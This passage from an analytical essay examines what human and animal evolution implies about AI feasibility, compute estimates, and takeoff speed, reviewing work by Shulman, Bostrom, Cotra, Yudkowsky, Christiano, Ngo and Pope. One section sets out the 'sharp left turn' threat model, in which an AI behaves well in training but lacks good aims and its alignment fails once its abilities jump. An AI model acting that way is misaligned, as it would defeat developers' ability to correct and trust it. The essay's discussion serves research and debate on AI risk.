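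Whales are a more independent case, because their last common ancestor with us lived before the dinosaurs died out. Inbal Arnon, Ellen Garland and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, divided eight years of humpback recordings into pieces at the points where the next sound became hard to predict, a cue babies use to find words. A few pieces were far more common than the rest, in the same proportions as words in human languages. Humpbacks learn songs from one another, as humans learn language, so this pattern may be a common result of passing sequences on. Nobody has shown that the pieces have meanings, which a language requires.

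Researchers can also read too much grammar into animal calls. A study reported that Japanese tits combine two calls through a simple form of Merge, but *No evidence for language syntax in songbird vocalizations* (Beckers, Huybregts and colleagues, 2024) argued that the birds might just react differently to different sounds. As in the dispute over Neanderthal hyoids, the evidence is useful only if an animal without the ability would behave differently.

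### Several origins instead of one

Arnon and nine colleagues brought much of this work together in *What enables human language? A biocultural framework*, published in *Science* in November 2025. They treat language as a combination of abilities with different histories, some biological and some cultural, and discuss three in detail: learning to produce new sounds, the growth of grammatical structure, and the motive to share information.

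Some parts of language give researchers more than one case to study. Songbirds, parrots, whales and bats have all evolved the ability to learn sounds, while our closest relatives have very little of it. Casten and colleagues report similar genetic changes in several mammals that learn their calls. New sign languages and laboratory transmission chains provide evidence about how structure develops, and studies of apes and young children provide evidence about the motive to share. Sign languages also show that language does not depend on speech, so researchers can study the histories of sound learning and grammar separately.

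Abilities with separate evolutionary histories may still rarely occur together. If each of three abilities arose independently in one lineage in 50, all three would occur together in about one lineage in 125,000. The combination would be more likely if one ability made the others more useful, as a motive to share might do for sound learning. Prokopenko and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and count symbolic language as a single hard step. If they are right, evidence about sound learning in birds has little bearing on how hard that step was. The new sign languages fit a gradual account of structure better, but they cannot be used to test whether there was such a step, because their creators' ancestors would already have taken it.

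### Are language models a second case?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the only learners besides humans that produce fluent human language. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, with no built-in rules of grammar. Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that their success undermines the claim that learners need an innate grammar. Chomsky had objected that such systems could learn languages no child could, so they reveal nothing about why human languages have the form they do.

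Researchers have tested that objection by training small models on altered text. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, scrambled English sentences or applied rules that depend on counting words, which no known language has. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English. Results from 2025 were less clear. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?*, tried 12 languages and found that a model could mostly, but not always, separate real languages from impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that in most comparisons the model learned the impossible version as easily as the real one.

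Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), think that language models can inform theories of how people learn and use language without replacing them. This seems right for questions about learning. One successful model is enough to prove that a system without a built-in grammar can learn much of syntax from text. It does not prove that children learn the same way, since a child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence and the largest models train on trillions.

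The models are much weaker evidence about the origin of language, because everything they learn from was written by people. If Kirby and his colleagues are right, languages have also adapted over many generations to be easy for human learners. A model trained on them therefore starts with the results of the process we want to explain, which makes it more like a new species raised by humans than a second origin of language.

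Some researchers avoid this problem by giving neural networks no human text, only a task that requires them to exchange messages, and studying the code that develops. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that the networks used their longest messages for the most frequent meanings, whereas people keep common words short. Speaking takes effort, but nothing in the networks' training favored short messages. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the messages became more like human words. The codes developed without human language, but people still chose the task, the meanings and the rewards.

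## Human evolution as proof that machine intelligence is within reach

Some researchers have argued that machine intelligence is feasible because human intelligence exists. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people built aeroplanes. Evolution had likewise produced several kinds of intelligent animal, so Moravec expected engineers to build intelligent machines in about the time other major technologies had taken.

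The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce human-level AI before long.

People have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to achieve the same result much faster. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

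Chalmers listed several ways to resist the argument. One was that evolution might have needed "an enormous amount of luck", and two years later Shulman and Bostrom showed how hard it is to rule that out.

### Solving the problem or rerunning evolution

Chalmers left open how engineers would build the AI. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments that differ on this point. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success is a sign that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one by their own methods. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could repeat the process on computers by starting with a population of simple programs, copying the best performers with random changes, and continuing for as many generations as necessary.

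Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers can match what evolution did. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for modern societies. People can plan and use theory, whereas evolution mostly explores small variations on what already exists.

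These examples show that engineers sometimes do better than evolution, but not that they always will. Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers must have some basis other than evolution. Anyone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even the problems that evolution can't solve doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### A success that every observer sees

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, brains can improve by small steps from the simplest nervous systems to ours, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Whatever the true fraction is, everyone who evolved and asks about it lives on a planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence.

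Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with civilisations as the reference class, that success is therefore no evidence for either possibility if the universe is large enough to contain some successes. The universe would have to be vastly larger than the part we can see if the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but not if they were one in 10²⁰ and life itself were common.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the opposite result. If the easy possibility is true, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA favours it by that factor. Even other evidence favouring the hard possibility by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference, so the objection fails for anyone who accepts SIA.

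Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA may favour intelligence that evolves fairly reliably over billions of years, combined with some obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and we see no sign of other civilisations. If intelligence usually evolved early and often, few observers would find themselves on an old planet with no visible neighbours, so SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution.

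They also describe a consequence that many people will count against SIA. Advanced civilisations might run computer simulations containing enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. Under SIA, even a slight suspicion that we are simulated can become near certainty.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

People who reject the self-indication assumption (SIA) need evidence from developments that observers could have existed without. Every ability that human intelligence depends on had to evolve somewhere in our ancestry, but we could have existed without intelligent octopuses. The selection effect therefore doesn't apply to intelligence outside our ancestry, just as it doesn't apply to echolocation in bats and would not apply to a second origin of life on Mars.

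Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and retreating several times, it wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools and seem to recognise themselves in mirrors. Moravec adds that elephants wearing bells have stuffed the bells with mud before stealing bananas at night.

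Each animal is evidence only about changes that happened after its lineage separated from ours. Our last common ancestor with elephants lived about 100 million years ago, and our last common ancestor with crows about 300 million years ago. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses are therefore the most informative of the three.

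A calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that 30 lineages besides our own began with a primitive nervous system, and that each had the same independent chance of evolving abilities like an octopus's. At least one of the 30 would succeed about 96% of the time if that chance was one in ten, but about 0.003% of the time if it was one in a million. Finding at least one such lineage outside our own ancestry therefore favours the higher chance by a Bayes factor of about 32,000. The number of lineages is invented, but the factor would still be large with a different number.

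This makes it unlikely that the hard part of evolving intelligence came between the first nervous systems and clever animals. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it should also make us less confident that intelligence was hard to evolve at all, because the probability that it was hard is the total across all the ways it could have been hard, and one of those now looks less likely.

### What the animals have in common with us

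The lineages started with features inherited from a common ancestor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been extremely improbable. The common ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which that ancestor already had. Some equally obscure feature may have made large brains possible later. If that feature arose by luck, octopuses and humans both benefited from the same lucky event.

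Another difficulty is that an animal's intelligence may not scale. Chess programs beat every human player, but programmers cannot easily adapt them to other tasks, and an octopus's brain may be limited in a similar way. In birds and mammals, large brains tend to go with slow, long lives (Amodio, 2019), while most octopuses live only a year or two. This suggests that octopus intelligence evolved under different conditions, which makes octopuses a more independent case. But a short life also leaves them little time to benefit from what they learn.

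No other animal has gone from crow-like or ape-like abilities to human ones. That would be evidence that the change is difficult if other species had been free to make it, but humans have driven many species to extinction and are now the dominant tool-users. If the first species to make the change usually blocks others in this way, most civilisations will find no intellectual equals on their planet, even where such intelligence evolves easily.

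Shulman concludes from the animal evidence that either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or there is a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the common ancestor had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. An improbable brain design would matter more to AI than an improbable origin of complex cells, because engineers already have computers and do not need to evolve cells.

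The timing of evolution also gives some evidence about recent steps. If there were seven hard steps, about as many as Shulman and Bostrom think the dates allow, and the last was the appearance of humans, the other six should fall at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six falls within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. So probably at most one hard step occurred in that time, though one could be enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

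This method cannot detect dead ends. On most planets, the first nervous system to evolve might be one that can never support human-level intelligence, and might keep better ones from appearing. The few planets that avoided this would have histories much like ours.

Shulman and Bostrom describe the objection as moderately defused under SSA. That seems right for the long stretch from primitive nervous systems to crows and octopuses, but generous for the stretch from there to humans, because we have only one case of it and the timing allows for one hard step.

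### What it would cost to rerun evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power to run them. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, assuming that evolution before the first neurons is irrelevant to AI.

They began with insects, of which there are about 10¹⁹. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans before farming add little to the total. There were fewer than 10⁷ of them, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, so together they had fewer than 10¹⁸.

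The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the amount of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 arithmetic operations for each second of simulated time, and a realistic model of the cell's electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million. Modelling the neuron's separate parts can raise this to about 10¹⁰. Treating groups of neurons as units could reduce it to about 1. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than nature:

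operations per second = neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10⁹

At the highest level of detail this is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹, or 10⁴⁴ operations per second. At the lowest it is 10³⁴. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their stated assumptions imply. Over a year, which is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the published range comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

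The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would multiply the K computer's speed by about 10¹⁵, to about 10³¹ operations per second, which is only just the bottom of the range.

Engineers could certainly avoid some of evolution's waste. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, as in the contest between parasites and immune systems. A programmer could select directly for intelligence and use short tests instead of simulating whole lives. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

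Other considerations raise the amount of computation needed. The estimate leaves out bodies and environments, which evolution did not have to simulate, and it assumes that one run is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, engineers should expect to need about a million runs, so the selection effect could make the estimate far too low. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms could succeed, and put more weight on the argument from problem difficulty.

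### The evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar estimate in Bio Anchors, an influential forecast of how much computing it would take to train human-level AI and when someone could afford it. Nobody knew the amount required, so Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology. Most of the attention went to guesses based on the human brain, but one, the evolution anchor, was based on the total computing done by all animal brains throughout evolution.

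Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations and says the calculation counted only nematode worms, because they are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. The full Bio Anchors forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

Cotra was fairly close on how fast spending would grow and chips would become cheaper. Most of the error came from algorithms, the methods that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of computing. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. Her forecast for algorithms, hardware and spending combined implied 3.6-fold growth each year, but actual growth was 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

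The forecast's record is a poor test of the evolution anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancelled out, and using only the most plausible brain-based guess would barely have changed the forecast date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, criticised the whole approach because he distrusted the biological anchors and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, as a few years of invention had made aeroplanes possible. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right to expect AI sooner, but the change of method he predicted has not happened. AI has improved through more computing and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky's distrust of the anchors does not depend on that prediction, and it looks well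 founded for the evolution anchor.

Forecasters have since brought their dates forward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. It also warns that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to show how reliable such models are.

### The computing behind the models of 2026

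Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers often publish too little for outsiders to calculate such figures directly, so Epoch AI infers some of them from a model's performance.

The strongest models may have needed less computation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, adds that the figure covers all stages of training. One reply points out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to have used more. One of the strongest is Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record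 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power equals that of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ in a year.

| Computation | Operations in all |
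|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020 | about 10²³ |
| Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 | below 10²⁶ |
| Training Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| All the world's AI chips running for a year | about 6 × 10²⁹ |
| Rerunning evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| The evolution anchor, according to Astral Codex Ten | 10⁴⁵ |
| Rerunning evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's upper figure | about 3 × 10⁵¹ |

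Even the lowest estimate for evolution is about 600 billion times the largest known training run. Dividing the table's evolution anchor by 10,000 would still leave it about 200 trillion times as large as that run. The training figures leave out developers' earlier experiments, which Epoch AI counts separately, but no plausible allowance for them would close the gap.

The amount of computing is an imperfect guide to a model's ability, even among current models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked some of their algorithmic improvements.

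### What the success of AI confirms

Moravec and Chalmers were right that engineers could produce machine intelligence, and Chalmers's timeline of "within centuries" now looks very cautious. By early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and some that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. They have improved since then. They still do not equal people at everything, but showing that machine intelligence is feasible does not require that.

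Moravec was much too optimistic about the date. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations on a million-pixel image every second. A standard research computer of the time, the PDP-10, took 160 seconds for each one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec thought engineers could close this gap in ten years and machines might equal people soon afterwards. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objected that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much processing power. The K computer was far more than 1.6 million times as fast as a PDP-10, but human-level AI did not arrive with it, since researchers also needed better methods.

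The amount of computing evolution used has held up as an upper limit on what AI would need, because nobody has needed more. But that limit was at least 600 billion times too high, so it did not help predict when AI would arrive. Nobody has learned how much computing a rerun of evolution would take either, since the developers of today's models did not attempt one. When a language model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm calculates how to adjust each of its internal connections to reduce the error. Natural selection has no such calculation to guide it and depends on which organisms happen to reproduce.

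The models learn from human writing, so they draw on what evolution and human culture had already produced. The whole gap is therefore a misleading measure of how much more efficient engineers are than evolution.

The success of AI is also evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. The selection effect doesn't apply to this evidence, because we would still be here if every attempt to build AI had failed. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard possibility, workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare and no path of gradual improvement leads to them. The steady improvement of AI is evidence against this, but it is weaker than it first appears, because engineers borrowed the idea of a neural network from brains and trained the models on human writing. A machine that became as capable without human text or a design inspired by brains would be much stronger evidence that intelligence is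 easy to find.

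## The jump from apes to humans and the speed of AI takeoff

Machine intelligence has proved feasible, much as Moravec and Chalmers expected. Some researchers also use human evolution to predict how fast AI will improve once it reaches roughly our level. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, which is recent in the history of animal brains, yet only humans have gone on to reach the Moon. If a fairly small change to an ape could make that much difference, perhaps a fairly small change to an AI could too.

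This inference needs more support than the one about feasibility, because it concerns speed and not just what is possible.

### A larger brain of the same kind

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the argument since at least 2008. A recent version appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and no special module for engineering. The main visible difference is that it is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew and improved gradually, yet humans ended up with abilities that no other animal approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence probably has at least one threshold, where slightly more of the same thing produces a very different result.

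Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes such a threshold in the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late. If the physicists had raised k by another 0.6%, the reaction would no longer have depended on those neutrons and would have doubled about every tenth of a second. For AI, the counterpart of k is how much further self-improvement each self-improvement makes possible.

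In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky is more cautious about brain size than the short version of the argument suggests. He writes that the fourfold difference "tells us very little", because most of the change was probably in how the brain works. He draws a more limited conclusion from the fact that brains grew at all. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better thinking and additional neurons must both have been worth the energy. This counts against the view that each gain in intelligence requires a far larger brain than the one before, but it does not show how big the gains were.

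Yudkowsky also considers how much evolution could have changed in 6 million years. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Six million years is 240,000 generations of 25 years, which is enough for about 270 such mutations to spread one after another, if each is useful only once the previous one is common. Many more could have spread at the same time, but there was little time to build a complicated new organ. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that most of the evolution of human intelligence happened before our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. He would be astonished if engineers built the equivalent of *Homo erectus* in 80 years and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*.

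Language models learned from human writing from the start and never passed through a stage resembling *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI, even if they were for humans. They suggest that the missing piece might be something else, such as long-term memory, and say that nobody knows how close it is.

### Whether an innovation spreads

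Yudkowsky debated these ideas online with Robin Hanson in 2008, and their posts were later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). One post is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched life evolve and are now arguing about the first humans. The sceptic argues that evolution has always taken a very long time to produce anything complicated, and that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans at exchanging ideas because they share 95% of our genes. The believer expects humans to leave chimpanzees far behind, but can only list possible reasons.

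The dialogue is a good warning against assuming that past rates of change will continue. But Yudkowsky wrote it knowing the outcome. A believer who made the same prediction about the first octopuses would have been wrong, and people rarely write dialogues about failed predictions.

Hanson replied that genes rarely pass between species, so when our ancestors acquired better brains, chimpanzees could not copy them, and the improvement could spread only as humans spread. People can copy one another's inventions, which has limited how far any one group gets ahead. Hanson asked why an AI's discoveries would not spread to other AIs in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that the important discoveries would be changes to the AI's own mind, which a human could not use even if they became public.

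Yudkowsky's answer is reasonable about humans, but Hanson was asking about other AIs. His expectation has held up well so far. In November 2026, about a week after Claude Fable 5.2 set its record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Rival companies read much of the same research and hire from the same pool of people. The tie is evidence about whether one developer will leave the others behind, but all of them could still advance very quickly together.

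### The sharp left turn

Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) uses the same comparison to make a claim about safety. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Soares expects that some AI will eventually become good at subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, much as humans reached the Moon without having evolved for rocket engineering. Soares expects that the AI's alignment will then fail to carry over to these new situations, even though its abilities do, and calls this a "sharp left turn".

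Evolution is again the precedent. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and so apes evolved a taste for food and sex. Their human descendants became able to reason about reproduction but did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it. Soares thinks that training could likewise produce an AI that behaves well without having good aims, and that developers would discover this only after its abilities had jumped.

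Soares does not think the leap requires an AI to rewrite itself, since humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He also lists the replies he usually hears, which he chose not to answer in that post: that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, that humans were not far above the evolutionary trend, and that culture can be invented only once. Others have since argued about the first and third at length.

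### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply to the ape argument is *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because they differ only slightly from humans but have had far less effect on the world.

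Christiano answers that evolution put little selection pressure on chimpanzees' ability to develop technology, because their survival depends very little on inventing tools or adding to a store of knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore go unused for millions of years. Even when such a change appeared, most of the benefit went to the group over many generations, while natural selection acts mainly on individuals. Once conditions changed to favor these abilities, evolution could improve them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early and usefulness to rise much more steadily.

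In *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky replied that evolution was not selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for making handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain happened to be general enough to design a reactor. He inferred that a small change to an ape can add a very wide range of abilities at once. Christiano's account explains why evolution took so long to find that change, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to rule out AI developers finding a similar one.

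He also rejects the idea that a technology with most of the right parts must produce much of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. No known non-human primate can drive with only ten times as many accidents as people have.

Yudkowsky granted that progress should look somewhat different when developers select for general ability. He described GPT-3 as more general than an animal at a similar stage, but shallower. Since then, language models have become useful for many kinds of work while remaining worse than people at others. This pattern is closer to what Christiano expected than to a jump from an AI that can do little to one that can do nearly everything.

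### Ngo's two conditions

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) that Christiano's reply holds only if some simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if people keep finding and using all the simple, powerful changes to their AIs. Ngo very roughly estimated the probability of the first condition at 50% and the second at 30%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 15%.

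*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a comment on the post, objects that the first condition is almost certainly true, because humans evolved from apes, probably without extraordinary luck. The second condition is also stricter than Christiano needs, because developers can miss some simple improvements for a while without causing a jump as large as ours.

Ngo's more interesting point is that culture may itself have a threshold. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f. The average number of people in a chain before someone gets it wrong is

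1/(1 − f)

At 90% accuracy the chain has ten people on average, at 95% it has 20, and at 99% it has 100. So if a species' memory and attention improve steadily, culture will be of little use to it for a long time and then suddenly become very valuable. On this account, Christiano is right that selection changed, but it changed because the apes' other abilities had crossed a threshold. AI might reach similar thresholds, where one more skill makes several existing ones far more useful.

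Ngo also doubted that developers would notice everything evolution missed. AI researchers, for example, largely gave up on neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers also shape a network's abilities only indirectly, by choosing a training task and hoping it produces the abilities they want. If they can train only on what is easy to measure, they may overlook useful abilities for much the same reason evolution did.

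### What each generation loses

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that humans jumped ahead of other apes because they found a way to pass on part of what they learn, so each generation could build on what the last had learned. In other animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and its descendants inherit only genes, which change slowly.

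Pope estimates that if a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it should still advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This speedup did not require a sudden improvement in individual brains, because they were already learning quickly but what they learned was being lost.

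The figure of 100,000 depends on treating one update in one brain as equal to one generation of selection across a whole species. Nobody knows whether this equivalence is right to within several orders of magnitude. But learning within a lifetime is so much faster than evolution that the main point would still hold after a large correction.

AI developers throw away far less learning than this. They put most of their computing into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they soon delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the new one, so saving all their learning would help only a little. Pope concludes that the human jump had a cause AI lacks, and is therefore not evidence that AI will jump.

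Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AIs could speed up AI research or collect their own training data faster than people can. He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of human culture, and argues that developers can already study early forms of them.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Pope in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope says humans took off because they taught each other and improved the culture they passed on. Mowshowitz argues that AIs do similar things when they help train better AIs and look for useful data. He sees no reason why many fast copies of a human-level researcher would not speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

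He also repeats Steven Byrnes's point that the language models of the time could not learn on their own as people do. A 2023 chatbot might work out something useful in a conversation and lose it when the conversation ended, unless its developers later trained a model on the record. This loss resembles an animal's lost learning more closely than anything in Pope's comparison, which considers only training. Much less learning is probably lost this way than in evolution, because the models have already absorbed so much human culture. But the loss still weakens Pope's claim that AI has no such bottleneck.

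*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much future AIs will learn on their own and how much people will supervise them. *Foom & Doom 1* goes further than Mowshowitz and argues that a fairly simple method of general intelligence remains undiscovered. It cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. If so, today's language models are a poor guide to the AI that will matter most.

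### Toddlers, apes and ravens

If humans advanced so far beyond apes because their brains were better in general, they should beat apes at most kinds of problem. If culture was the cause, their advantage should be greatest in learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested these predictions in 2007 with 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, one set of tasks tested judgements about space, quantity and cause, and the other tested social skills such as imitating a solution and communicating without words.

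Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes only about a third of the time. This favours the cultural explanation, and its defenders cite this experiment more often than any other.

The equal scores on the physical tasks are weak evidence that children and apes have similar general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens, whose brains are much smaller. A test on which ravens, monkeys and apes score alike may not detect differences in general intelligence. The children were also toddlers, while some of the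 chimpanzees were fully grown. The social result is more secure because the children showed a clear advantage, although both groups worked with a human partner, which may have favored the children.

Other studies make the two explanations harder to separate. *Reading wild minds* describes simple competitive games between people and seven primate species. How well a species could model its opponent depended on its brain size, not the size of its social group, and there was a gap between great apes and humans. This fits the view that social skill partly reflects general brainpower.

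Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better. Forss and colleagues think that animals with more chances to learn from others come under stronger selection for learning in general. If that also happened to our ancestors, culture made individual brains better and better brains made culture more useful, so neither should get all the credit.

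### Neurons and stone tools

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly what is expected for a primate brain of that size. Estimates for chimpanzees are around 28 billion. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that a human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain. It does not favor either explanation, because an enlarged brain could have crossed a threshold of its own or simply have become good enough to sustain culture. Total neuron count is also a poor measure of intelligence across different kinds of animal. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum.

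*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. For most of that time, people with brains about as large as ours lived by hunting and gathering. Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large, never lived any other way. *Chimpanzee material culture* calls the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. The gap between chimpanzees and the humans who landed on the Moon therefore includes thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, which a larger brain does not provide by itself.

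Yudkowsky could reply that 200,000 years is only about 3% of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so the change was still abrupt by evolutionary standards. That is true, but it doesn't explain what caused the change, and we need to know the cause to tell whether AI will behave similarly.

Stone tools provide the longest record of cumulative culture, in which each generation learns from the last and adds to what it learned. In 2024, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools from the past 3.3 million years. The sequences stayed short until about 600,000 years ago, when some became much longer. Paige and Perreault took this as a sign that people had begun to depend on knowledge that no individual could easily reinvent. Brains had been growing for more than a million years by then, which suggests that brain size alone was not enough to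 produce complex tools. But brains were also growing while the tools became more complicated, so the record does not cleanly separate the effects of brain size from those of cumulative culture.

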